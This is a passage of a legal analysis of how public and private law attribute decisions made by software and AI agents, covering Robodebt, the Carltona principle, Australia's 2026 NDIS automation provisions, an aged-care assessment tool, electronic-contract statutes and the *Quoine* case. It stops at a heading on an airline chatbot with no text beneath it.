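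The provision also did little to show who had let the software diverge from the law. The people involved worked at two agencies, and even after using its investigative powers, the Ombudsman described what teams had assumed without identifying individuals. The royal commission could say much more about particular ministers and officials in Robodebt, but few people with a wrong debt or a cancelled payment can expect an inquiry on that scale. Officials also leave their jobs, and the commission recommended making it clear that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads, which would at least prevent them from ending an inquiry by resigning.

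Publishing the business rules, as recommendation 17.1 proposed, would have been more useful to the 964 job seekers. In 2022 a welfare lawyer could have compared the word "may" in the Act with a rule that cancelled every payment once an officer had rejected the job seeker's excuse, and seen the mismatch without access to anyone's file. Publication would not have shown who approved the rule, so agencies would also need to record who is responsible for each version and when that person last checked it against the law. An agency might still ignore a problem that outsiders had pointed out, as Robodebt's managers did. Publication also would not remove the structural sources of harm that Carney wants reformers to address, such as the pressure for savings behind Robodebt.

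The same change of wording would have a much larger effect in Case A. Suppose Parliament amended the statute to say the agency "may" suspend a payment instead of "must", and nobody updated the AI agent. The 9,900 previously correct suspensions a day would become unlawful, along with the 100 that were already wrong. The agent's outputs would look the same as before, and the chief executive would still be the legal decision-maker for each one. If the mistake lasted as long as it did in the Targeted Compliance Framework, the agency would make more than five million unlawful suspensions.

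## Whether the Carltona principle can cover a machine

Where no statute treats a computer's output as somebody's decision, a department that automates a minister's power may try to rely on the Carltona principle. It would argue that if an official's decision counts as the minister's, a program's decision can too. No court appears to have ruled on this. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers on 5 November 2025, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales cited no case on the point and warned against assuming that the principle extends to automated systems. He noted that legislators often give no thought to automation even when they write modern statutes.

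Lawyers have argued about this since about 2018. In *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, Oswald (2018) quoted an assumption behind English public law, that a human or a body of humans takes each decision and that some human will answer for it. She thought software challenged this assumption, but that the existing rules were flexible enough to govern software that helps a human decide. In 2019 the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe called for a closer look at how administrative law, including its rules on delegation, applies to automated decisions. Two later writers disagreed about how much those rules could achieve.

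### The case for extending it

Lord Greene's first reason for the principle in 1943 was that ministers have too much to do. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, shows how readily judges have used this reasoning since. In one case they held that the Metropolitan Police Commissioner could let his officers set conditions on demonstrations, partly because there were so many applications. In another, they thought it unrealistic to expect a Secretary of State to consider every motorway speed restriction. Departments often buy software for the same reason, so a court that followed these cases might well conclude that Parliament had impliedly allowed automation.

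But a large caseload shows only that the minister needs help, and officials can provide it, as they did before departments had the software. Officials cost more, but a court might want a better reason than cost. Lord Sales's Singapore lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025) discusses *Johnson*, a 2020 case about universal credit. Some claimants received two months' wages in one assessment period because their normal payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, and their benefit dropped sharply. The government argued that a simple rule allowed it to automate the calculation for millions of people, but the Court of Appeal held the rule irrational. This suggests that judges will not treat the convenience of automation as a necessity, although *Johnson* was not about who had made the decision.

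Lord Greene's other reason, accountability to Parliament, helps the department more. A minister can answer for a program's mistakes just as for an official's. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, argues that the Carltona principle therefore fits software better than delegation does, because software cannot hold the legal responsibility that a delegate takes on.

Casale wants to extend the principle mainly to restrict automation. She is concerned with machine learning, where software derives its own rules from data and even experts may be unable to trace how it reached a result. A judge who cannot follow the software's reasoning can still ask whether the minister was entitled to hand over the decision. Extending the principle to software would also subject it to the limits that courts have set for officials.

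A department could also argue that software is only a tool. The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, whom Casale discusses, doubt that courts would see the use of an algorithm as delegation, because software has no interests of its own, officials specify its goals, and the law already lets officials rely on measuring devices. Casale replies that machine learning can pick up correlations that nobody specified, and that a system may keep changing after a department starts using it. Her reply weakens the comparison with calculators, though it is weaker for a system that changes only when someone retrains it.

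A more basic problem with the instrument argument is that it does not identify who is using the agent to make the decision. An official who uses a calculator to reach a decision has made that decision, so the department needs the Carltona principle only to attribute it to the minister. In Case A, no official uses the agent's output to decide anything about the claimant.

### The case against

A Carltona official is a suitable person who can weigh a case and explain the decision afterwards. The inspectors in *Oladehinde* qualified partly because of their long experience. Casale suggests that courts could apply a similar test to software, perhaps looking for consistency instead of experience. She thinks that, at the least, a minister could not lawfully use a system so flawed that no reasonable minister would rely on it.

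Consistency is a poor substitute for experience because an agent can make the same mistake every time, such as counting every duplicate payslip twice. The minister would learn more from tests on realistic files, and a department that had run them could fairly say that it had chosen its software with care. The department might even know more about the software's error rate than about a new official's.

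But nobody can cross-examine software, as lawyers could have asked to do with the inspectors in *Oladehinde*. A manager can also ask an official why she stopped a payment, and discipline her if she did not read the file. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, Bateman (2019) bases his objection on this kind of responsibility. He argues that public law normally attributes the use of a statutory power to a human who bears political and social responsibility for it, and assumes that someone can give clear reasons. He thinks that, until automated systems meet those standards, lawyers should be sceptical of claims that departments can automate statutory powers.

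Control is harder to assess. *Bourgass* tied the principle to a minister's ability to direct the decision. A minister can order a change to a program and have it apply to every case the next morning, which a few hundred officials could not be expected to match. However, departments often buy their software from private companies, and Butler sees serious doubt about whether the principle covers private parties. A developer may have chosen the training data and decided which kinds of error to tolerate. Williams (2022), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses that a private supplier's involvement must not displace the public authority's accountability. That is right, but the minister must then answer for choices that perhaps nobody in the department made or understood.

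Casale also relies on *Adams*, where the gravity of detention without trial helped persuade the court that the Secretary of State had to decide personally. She would let software make minor decisions but restrict it in areas such as predicting who will reoffend. *Adams* does not quite support this, because the court was choosing between the Secretary of State and a junior minister, and a judge who followed it would exclude experienced civil servants as well as software. A court that wanted to allow officials but exclude machines would do better to rely on *Oladehinde*, under which the question is whether the decision-maker suits the particular work.

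The objections to extending the principle to machines seem stronger than the arguments for it when a decision calls for judgement about an individual, but they are weaker when the decision needs only arithmetic.

### What Parliament's computer provisions imply

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets an authorised officer or a computer make certain benefit decisions. If a power to act through officers already included computers, Parliament would not have needed to mention them.

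A tax tribunal reasoned this way in *Khan Properties Ltd v HMRC* (2017), the nearest decided case, which Lord Sales described in an earlier lecture, *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023). HMRC, the UK tax authority, had charged a taxpayer £100 for filing a return late, and the tribunal found that a computer had issued the penalty automatically. Tax law required an officer to make the decision and contained nothing like section 2, so the tribunal concluded that the computer could not make it. Parliament responded with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC use a computer to do anything that a tax officer may do.

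*Khan Properties* does not settle the matter, because the First-tier Tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the power in question belonged to officers rather than a minister. The argument from section 2 is also limited, because Parliament sometimes spells out a power just to remove doubt, and an Act about benefits is weak evidence of what an earlier Parliament meant in an Act about immigration. Still, each new provision of this kind makes it a little harder for a department to argue that it never needed one.

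The department could reply that courts read statutes as "always speaking", so old words can cover new technology. But Lord Sales cited a 2023 value added tax case as a limit on this. The Supreme Court held in that case that the word "newspapers" did not include digital editions, because the change in technology had produced a different kind of thing. A department would therefore have to show that an automated decision is still the kind of decision Parliament had in mind. Lord Sales also thought a department might justify automation under the rule that public bodies have implied powers to do what is reasonably incidental to their functions, but that much would depend on the particular statute.

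In the 2025 lecture he added that courts will have to consider whether a system's output is legally a "decision". The Australian judges in *Pintarich* required a mental process. Casale says UK law has no such requirement and that judges there have usually reviewed only the final outcome. If so, an English court could accept that the software had produced a decision and still hold that the decision was not the minister's.

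Lord Sales would prefer Parliament to deal with automation expressly, but he doubts it will find the time. Law reform bodies may make legislating easier. The Law Commission of England and Wales included a project on public sector automated decisions in its September 2025 programme, and New Zealand's Law Commission announced a review in April 2026. Neither project changes the law a court would apply today.

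### Surrendering and fettering discretion

A minister who may act through others must still make sure that somebody exercises the discretion. Two related rules protect this requirement, and both apply whether software only advises an official or acts alone.

Under the rule against surrendering a discretion, a decision-maker may not let someone else dictate the decision. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to extract minerals from certain land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The housing minister was entitled to seek his colleague's opinion and give it weight. But the policy made an objection decisive, so the court held that he had not made the decision himself.

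A public body fetters its discretion when it applies a policy so rigidly that individual circumstances cannot make a difference. It may adopt a general policy and follow it in most cases, provided it is willing to listen to someone who says her case is different. But Williams notes that courts have sometimes let human officials apply a policy almost automatically, and Lord Sales said that judges increasingly value consistent policies. The rule against fettering does not apply where a statute leaves the body no choice.

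Lord Sales thought these rules might make it unlawful to automate a discretionary power without oversight from the person who holds it. A program applies the same model to everyone, and someone's case may involve a relevant fact its designers never considered. He also doubted that AI was yet suited to judgements such as whether a person is "of good character". Software could safely flag cases for an official to examine. It could also recommend an outcome, if the official has the authority and competence to reject the recommendation, considers all the relevant data, and provides more than token oversight.

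Judges have been fairly relaxed about officials relying on advice from other people. In *New College London*, the Supreme Court considered a visa system that relied on colleges to confirm that they had accepted a student. The confirmation was strong but not conclusive evidence, and immigration officials still refused a significant number of applicants who had one, so the officials had kept the final decision. Butler thinks a court could treat a software recommendation in the same way, which would leave little room for a challenge as long as an official makes the final decision.

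Casale is more optimistic about such a challenge. She relies on a 2005 case in which the Audit Commission lawfully adopted another inspectorate's scores for councils. The court noted that the scoring system was "transparent and objective", so the Commission could be taken to have accepted its weightings. An official cannot be taken to have accepted the weightings of an opaque system, and Casale concludes that a court would probably follow *Lavender* instead. Butler's view seems closer to how judges have decided these cases, but Casale has identified a good reason for courts to treat software differently.

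There is evidence that an official with the final say may do little to correct a machine's errors. Casale cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people were right 59% of the time when they relied on faulty automation and 97% of the time without it. Butler gives a larger example, in which an exam provider ran voice-recognition software over recordings of an English test for student visas after a 2014 BBC investigation into cheating. The process flagged 97% of 58,000 results as fraudulent. Although that proportion was implausibly high, the Home Office relied on the findings to withdraw thousands of visas.

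In Case A, four officials who spent ten seconds on each file could approve all 10,000 suspensions in a day. The department could then say that officials had made every final decision. The officials would fail Lord Sales's test, because nobody can consider a claimant's circumstances in ten seconds, but a claimant would have to find out how they had reviewed the files to prove it.

Butler argues that this focus on the final decision makes the law both too lax and too strict. It allows an official to approve the output of badly designed software, yet it may prohibit full automation even where a senior person has decided every important feature of the design. He finds a possible alternative in *Noon v Matthews* (2014), which concerned prosecutions of unlawful punt operators on the River Cam. The court held that the river's Conservators had to set the prosecution policy themselves but could let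 their river manager decide whether to prosecute in each case.

Applied to Case A, this would require the minister or a senior official to decide how certain the agent must be before it stops a payment, and which claims it must send to a human. One person could make and defend these few choices, but could not review 10,000 suspensions a day. This division between policy and execution is attractive, and it resembles the suggestion in *Davis* that a minister could set objective criteria in advance. But Butler acknowledges that the higher courts have not adopted it and that the line is hard to draw. Even if a court did adopt it, the river manager, unlike the agent, was a person who could consider each case.

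### Case A under the Carltona principle alone

Suppose a minister has the power to suspend payments, the benefits agency is part of the minister's department, and no statute mentions computers.

If the principle extends to the AI agent, every suspension is legally the minister's decision, including the 100 wrong ones each day. The woman whose payslip the agent counted twice knows whose decision to challenge and can ask for the payments she missed. She does not have to show that anyone was careless. But if the statute gives the minister discretion and the agent never exercises it, all 10,000 suspensions are probably unlawful, like the job seekers' cancelled payments.

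She may struggle to get an explanation. The department could ask a human official who had handled the file, but it would have to reconstruct what the agent did. Lord Sales thinks courts should carefully examine reasons produced afterwards, especially when the responsible official cannot explain the output. The minister also answers to Parliament, but an MP who asks about one suspension may learn only that the system made it.

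If the principle does not extend to the agent, she can argue that nobody lawfully suspended her payments and claim them from the department. The 9,900 people whose suspensions were correct each day could make the same argument. Over a year of 250 working days, 2.5 million suspensions would be in doubt. A judge might refuse a remedy to people whose payments an official would have stopped anyway, and Parliament might well legislate, as it did after *Khan Properties*. People who gained from automation would also be at risk, because an award of benefit that only the agent had approved would have no better legal basis.

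To use this argument, she would first have to find out that no official had decided her case, but a letter sent in the minister's name would look the same whether an official or the agent had stopped her payments.

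## Letting computers make judgements in an official's name

Parliament can end the argument about the Carltona principle by passing a statute that deems a computer's decision to be an official's. That works well enough for arithmetic, which anyone can check. But many statutes let an official act only if "satisfied" of something, or leave the official a choice. When a program applies a statute like that, the deeming clause attributes to the official an opinion that nobody formed about a particular person.

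Older clauses such as section 6A seem to allow this without mentioning it. In 2026 the Australian Parliament addressed it explicitly in legislation on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability.

### What the NDIS bill allowed

The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026, mainly to slow growth in the scheme's spending, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The scheme then had about 774,000 participants. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out the government's case for automation. The agency that runs the scheme processes more than 660,000 claims a day, which its staff could not do by hand.

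Under the bill, the agency's chief executive can arrange in writing for computer programs to take "administrative action", which counts "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own. This expressly includes an "evaluative determination", so a program may exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. The bill lists four sections of the NDIS Act that the chief executive may automate. Three concern claims, payments and maximum prices, and the fourth sets out what goes into many participants' plans. The government says it included the fourth so that software can sort supports into groups, but the bill lists the whole section. The minister can add other sections through an instrument that Parliament can veto.

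Before a program makes an evaluative determination, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" specifying circumstances in which the determination must "always" go a particular way. The chief executive must be satisfied that that outcome is consistent with how he or she could decide such cases, and that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect. All other cases go to a human. In the government's example, a program approves a claim for equipment if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. If the claim fails any of these tests, the program passes it to an official rather than refusing it.

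The chief executive therefore does form an opinion in advance about a class of cases, and the law treats it as if the chief executive had formed it about each participant. The division of work was similar in *Noon v Matthews*, where the river's Conservators set the prosecution policy and their manager applied it, except that the manager could still think about each case.

The word "always" is harder to reconcile with the rule against fettering, which requires a decision-maker to listen to someone who says her case is different. The two conflict only if facts that the program ignores could matter to the decision. No such facts could matter when the only question is whether a claim arrived within 90 days, so an official who is "satisfied" that it was late has made no real judgement.

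### The objections

In a submission to a Senate inquiry, the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, opposed the automation provisions. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, accepted that automation could help the scheme but called the breadth of the new powers unprecedented.

They objected mainly to automating judgement at all. They compared two hypothetical benefits, one for everyone listed as a citizen in a database and one for citizens at risk of poverty. A program can check the database, but deciding who is at risk of poverty means weighing circumstances that the program's designers may not have foreseen. They wanted the bill to rule out automated discretion unless it clearly benefited the person concerned.

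The government replies that the instrument keeps "truly discretionary" matters with humans. But Brennan and colleagues pointed out that the chief executive writes the instrument and Parliament cannot veto it. The chief executive also decides whether the criteria are objective enough for a program. The requirement for objective criteria may become a weaker limit as software improves, because a language model will answer almost any question, including whether a doctor's letter shows that someone is at risk of poverty. A better test would be whether careful officials would agree on the answer. The institute's claim that explicit authority for automated discretion is unprecedented is less convincing, since section 541A of the Biosecurity Act already allows electronic decisions "without any state of mind being formed".

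The institute also objected to the minister's power to add sections, which could in theory extend automation to the whole scheme. To add a section that involves judgement, the minister need only be satisfied that doing so is "appropriate". The government said it had left sections off the list because the systems for them were unfinished. It was considering, for example, automated checks of applicants' age and residency. The institute replied that a government that cannot yet show a system works should not ask for authority to use it. That argument is strong for decisions about someone's funding, but weaker for checking a date of birth.

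Correcting mistakes is another weak point. The chief executive may replace a program's decision that is not "correct or preferable", and may backdate the new decision to the day of the original. Most older Australian provisions leave unclear when a replacement decision takes effect. But the chief executive cannot delegate this or any other automation power, and has no duty to consider a request for a replacement. If a program decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would need 11 hours a day to make the 66 corrections at ten minutes each.

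The government wanted the chief executive to be responsible for automation. That is a good reason to stop junior staff from automating decisions, but not to stop them from correcting automated decisions. The institute asked Parliament to let ordinary officers make corrections.

It also feared that participants might lose internal review, because the NDIS Act bars the chief executive from reviewing decisions he or she was involved in. The bill deals with this by allowing the chief executive to personally review a program's decision. The chief executive is thus the decision-maker for all purposes, but is not considered too closely involved to review the decision. People can also still appeal a program's decision to the tribunal if they could have appealed the same decision made by a human.

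The institute's concern about a separate set of planning rules is more serious. Under the government's proposals, staff would interview participants using a tool called I-CAN and could not alter the support plan the tool generated. The assessment would be only an "input" to the plan, so the tribunal could order another assessment but not change the plan. In 2024–25, 73% of the tribunal's NDIS cases ended with a changed decision. People tend to appeal the decisions they have most reason to doubt, so this is not the agency's overall error rate, but it shows how much participants could lose. The bill did not list the sections on the new planning system among those that could be automated, although the minister could add them later.

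### Duties without much consequence

The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do. These steps might include legal checks, testing and audits. If the chief executive fails to take them, the program's decisions are still valid unless something else is wrong with them. According to the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, this rule is necessary to avoid casting doubt on thousands of payments a day and does not affect the availability of judicial review.

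The concern about payments is reasonable, but a participant who proves that nobody tested the software still needs to find an error in her own decision to show that it was unlawful.

The agency must disclose that a computer took the action in any notice the law already requires, but omitting this does not invalidate the decision. It must also publish which sections it has automated and describe the kinds of errors and corrections in its annual report. Brennan and colleagues asked for much more: an explanation of the factual and legal basis for each decision, notice to people affected by an error, independent testing with published error rates, and outside oversight. They also wanted safeguards for automation that the agency believes needs no statutory authority, such as the automatic renewal of plans.

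### From bill to Act

The House of Representatives made one change to the automation provisions on 1 July. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the chief executive must publish certain details at least seven days before automation starts. The memorandum specifies that the chief executive must publish the proposed instrument seven days before making it. A disability organisation can read the instrument in a week, but the chief executive has no duty to respond to its comments.

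The Senate made further amendments on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists none to the automation provisions, but it does list a new safeguard on debts. The agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and explain any decision to recover the money. This protection is sensible after Robodebt, and close to what the institute had wanted for automated decisions generally.

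The bill is now Act No. 66 of 2026, dated 20 August and listed as in force on the Federal Register of Legislation (*National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act*, 2026). The automation provisions were due to start on the seventh day after royal assent. Judging by the government's lists of amendments, Parliament enacted them much as introduced but added the seven-day notice. The lists show no change to the chief executive's exclusive power to correct errors or the minister's power to extend automation.

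### The aged-care tool that assessors could not overrule

While considering the NDIS bill, Parliament was also dealing with complaints about the Integrated Assessment Tool, which helps determine how much support older Australians receive at home. An assessor visits the person and enters answers into the tool. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes a rules-based algorithm that then sorts people into funding levels. A separate algorithm sets their priority for home support.

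Assessors could override the results until 1 November 2025. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to end this was made before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. iTnews reported that after the change, some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were put in a lower category, and the assessor could not change it.

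By spring 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those 224 decisions. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. As with the NDIS appeals, the people who asked for a review probably had the strongest cases.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found the department's administration of the system unreasonable and said that, without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments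 in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing officials to replace the tool's result when it was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The Senate had already passed a bill, sponsored by senators from several parties, to restore the override, but as of July the House had not passed it. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November for an immediate change to the law. The department has so far offered a narrower route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and an independent review due to report in the first half of that year.

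The department has a fair point that money is limited and that a standard tool can share it out consistently. Assessors who could override the algorithm freely might favour the people in front of them over those still waiting. But the department could require written reasons for each override and check whether some assessors overrode it far more often than others. The overrides would also show where the algorithm was going wrong.

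On paper, the NDIS provisions are better, because a case the instrument doesn't cover goes to a human before the program decides it. Under the aged-care tool, a human was involved in every case but had lost the power to change the result. In both systems, the staff most likely to notice a mistake cannot simply replace the computer's decision.

### Disclosure and the proposed safeguards

The NDIS agency must disclose which sections it has automated, but other agencies have been much less open. In January 2026, the information commissioner found that four of 23 agencies disclosed automated decisions, but they were unclear about how they used automation. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, iTnews reported. None of the 23 had published a policy on its use.

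Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed general rules in September 2026, which OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises. Her bill would prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a significant action, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and enable humans to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and allow the Commonwealth Ombudsman to audit them.

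This would cover most of what the Human Technology Institute found missing from the NDIS bill. Much would depend on the exceptions, because the NDIS agency could argue that its instruments turn judgements into objective rules. OPAX records no progress on the private member's bill after its introduction on 7 September, and such bills rarely become law without government support.

The government is working on its own framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. In August 2025 the department published a summary and said it would use the responses to implement the Robodebt commission's recommendation. In July 2026 the government named the framework as one of five AI safety priorities, but the rules still had to be developed. Parliament therefore passed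 the NDIS provisions before the government had settled the general safeguards meant to make such provisions consistent.

### The official as scapegoat

Naming an official as the decision-maker may seem unfair if the official has little control over the software. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. The person shields the system and its makers from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

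The aged-care assessors fit the description well. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department blamed the assessors for inappropriate results, although they could not correct the tool. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, said the department had "missed the point". An assessor should be responsible for entering a wrong answer, but not for the weight the algorithm gives to a correct one.

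Under the NDIS provisions, a program can make decisions only if the chief executive personally arranges it, and nothing requires him or her to do so. Because the chief executive's name will be on every decision, he or she has a reason to ask for test results first and to insist on a way to switch the system off. If the law attributed the decisions to "the agency", everyone involved could more easily assume that somebody else had checked, as the two teams behind the unlawful cancellations did.

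This reply works only if the official can realistically refuse. The NDIS changes are meant to reduce spending growth by $37.8 billion over four years, and a chief executive who holds up part of them will need a good explanation. Naming a responsible official is also not enough on its own, since ministers and senior officials had the authority to stop Robodebt and kept it going. It is probably best to name the most junior person who can actually stop the system, and to record any warnings that person receives. Deeming a decision to be the chief executive's should not, by itself, count as a finding that the chief executive was careless.

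### Case A with a judgement to make

Suppose the statute in Case A allows the chief executive to suspend a payment when a claimant earns more than £1,200 in a month, but only if satisfied that suspension is reasonable. Suppose also that a provision copied from the NDIS bill applies. The chief executive issues an instrument under which suspension is always reasonable if payroll records show earnings above £1,200 and the claimant has no dependent children. If 8,000 of the 10,000 daily cases meet those conditions, officials must consider the other 2,000. At ten minutes a case, that takes about 48 officials instead of 238.

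One claimant with no children earned £1,300 and used the extra money to pay rent arrears and avoid eviction. The AI agent suspends her payment. The law treats the chief executive as satisfied that this is reasonable, even though the chief executive has never heard of her and the agent had no instruction to ask about her rent.

She can find out more than a claimant under section 6A could. Her notice discloses that a computer made the decision, the published instrument contains the rule it applied, and the chief executive is responsible for that rule. She can ask the chief executive to replace the decision. If she has a right of appeal, a tribunal can take the eviction into account.

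She could also argue that no sensible chief executive would think suspension was *always* reasonable for people without children. If a court agreed, the other suspensions under the same rule, two million over a year of 250 working days, would be in doubt. The NDIS provisions protect a program's decisions when the chief executive has not taken reasonable steps or has left the computer out of the notice, but the government's explanation does not extend that protection to a defective instrument.

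The chief executive might try to avoid this by telling the agent to suspend payments unless it finds "serious hardship" in the claimant's bank statements and letters. That could well save this claimant's payment. But two careful officials might disagree about what counts as serious hardship, so the chief executive would struggle to call it an objective circumstance. The agent would judge each case itself, and each suspension would be made in the chief executive's name even though the chief executive had not decided, even in general terms, what hardship was serious enough.

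## Contracts and statements made by software

Private law has had less trouble than public law with acts that no human considered, because people can bind themselves by almost any conduct. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning treated a car park's ticket machine as its owner's offer, which a driver accepted by putting money in. In 2007 the English High Court held that insurance policies issued by software bound the insurers, even if an insurer did not yet know a policy existed. The insurers had set the criteria in advance and invited brokers to use the system. The Singapore Court of Appeal discussed both cases in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

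An AI agent can agree to terms that nobody chose, whereas a car park's owner chooses the words on the ticket and the insurers chose their criteria. Legislators began to address contracts made by software well before such agents existed.

### The electronic-contract statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has enacted. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to a message, without an individual reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form a contract.

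In their commentary, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool, and despite the name they did not think of it as a legal agent. They said that the intention to contract comes from the way people program and use it. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed the actions of an "automated message system" or the resulting contract.

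Both rules mainly remove an objection. In Case B, the retailer could not avoid the refund just by showing that no employee had seen the promise. The customer would still need to show that the promise was the retailer's and that it was legally binding. Section 9 of UETA covers the first point by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to the drafters' commentary, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. The 2005 convention has no article on attribution.

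### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, filled that gap in July 2024 with a Model Law that countries can enact. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. The court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the particular action.

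Article 7 is a deeming rule for private law. Like section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act, it attributes to a legal person an act that no human considered. Section 6A names the office-holder in advance, but under article 7 a court must identify the user from the circumstances. In Case B that is easy, because the retailer put the agent on its own website. If a shopper uses an assistant run by a technology company, article 7 will usually attribute the assistant's acts to the shopper, who may then have a separate claim against the company.

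An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. A country that wants an exception can enact article 8, which is optional. Under article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the retailer's agent offered a £900 television for £9, the retailer might well meet both conditions. If the agent offered it for £850, a customer would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the retailer would have to honour the price.

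Retailers may find the first condition hard to meet because language models are known to make mistaken promises, and a customer could argue that a business using one should expect them. The guide applies the test to the particular action, so the retailer can reply that it could foresee some mistakes but not this one.

Article 10 adds that using an automated system is not in itself an excuse for breaking the law. The Model Law does not require anyone to disclose how the system works or to keep its logs, but businesses can address these matters by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides terms for this purpose, written for the European Law Institute. The Institute had not adopted the May 2026 draft.

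### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

The court in *Quoine* had to decide what happens when programs on both sides make a contract that no sensible person would have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed most of the orders that kept the market supplied with buyers and sellers, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded there with software written mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

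On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its program to match, so the program could no longer read outside prices. Quoine's exchange then ran short of orders. On 19 April its software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's.

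Mr Boonen had given his software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to use when the exchange had no orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether that was worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's conditions that made completed orders "irreversible".

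Quoine argued that the trades were not binding because the two customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party did not know but ought to have known, a court may still set the contract aside if that party behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what someone knew when the contract was formed, and no human knew about the trades at that moment.

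Four of the five judges looked at the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's software was deterministic (it always produced the same output from the same input), so its behaviour reflected choices Mr Boonen had made when he wrote it. The judges asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They would also have counted anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. The defence failed because he had wanted to keep the software running and had not thought about forced purchases for borrowers. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

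B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract, though it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The court did not decide the amount of damages.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. B2C2 had answered this the next morning, when it saw the results and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, because nobody suggested that doing so would harm B2C2 or any third party.

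The majority fairly pointed out that the parties had chosen to trade automatically and could have agreed on a right to cancel. But its test suits AI agents badly. The developer of a language model knows nothing about a particular sale, and the deployer may have told the agent only to "get a good price". A court that looks for a guilty state of mind in either of them will usually find none, and the other side will keep its windfall. Mance's test works whether or not anyone chose the price. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

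Article 8 of the Model Law is closer to Mance's approach, but it gives no test for what a party "should have known" if its software made the deal while the party was asleep. The negotiators considered adding a rule about state of mind but left the matter to judges.

### The airline's chatbot

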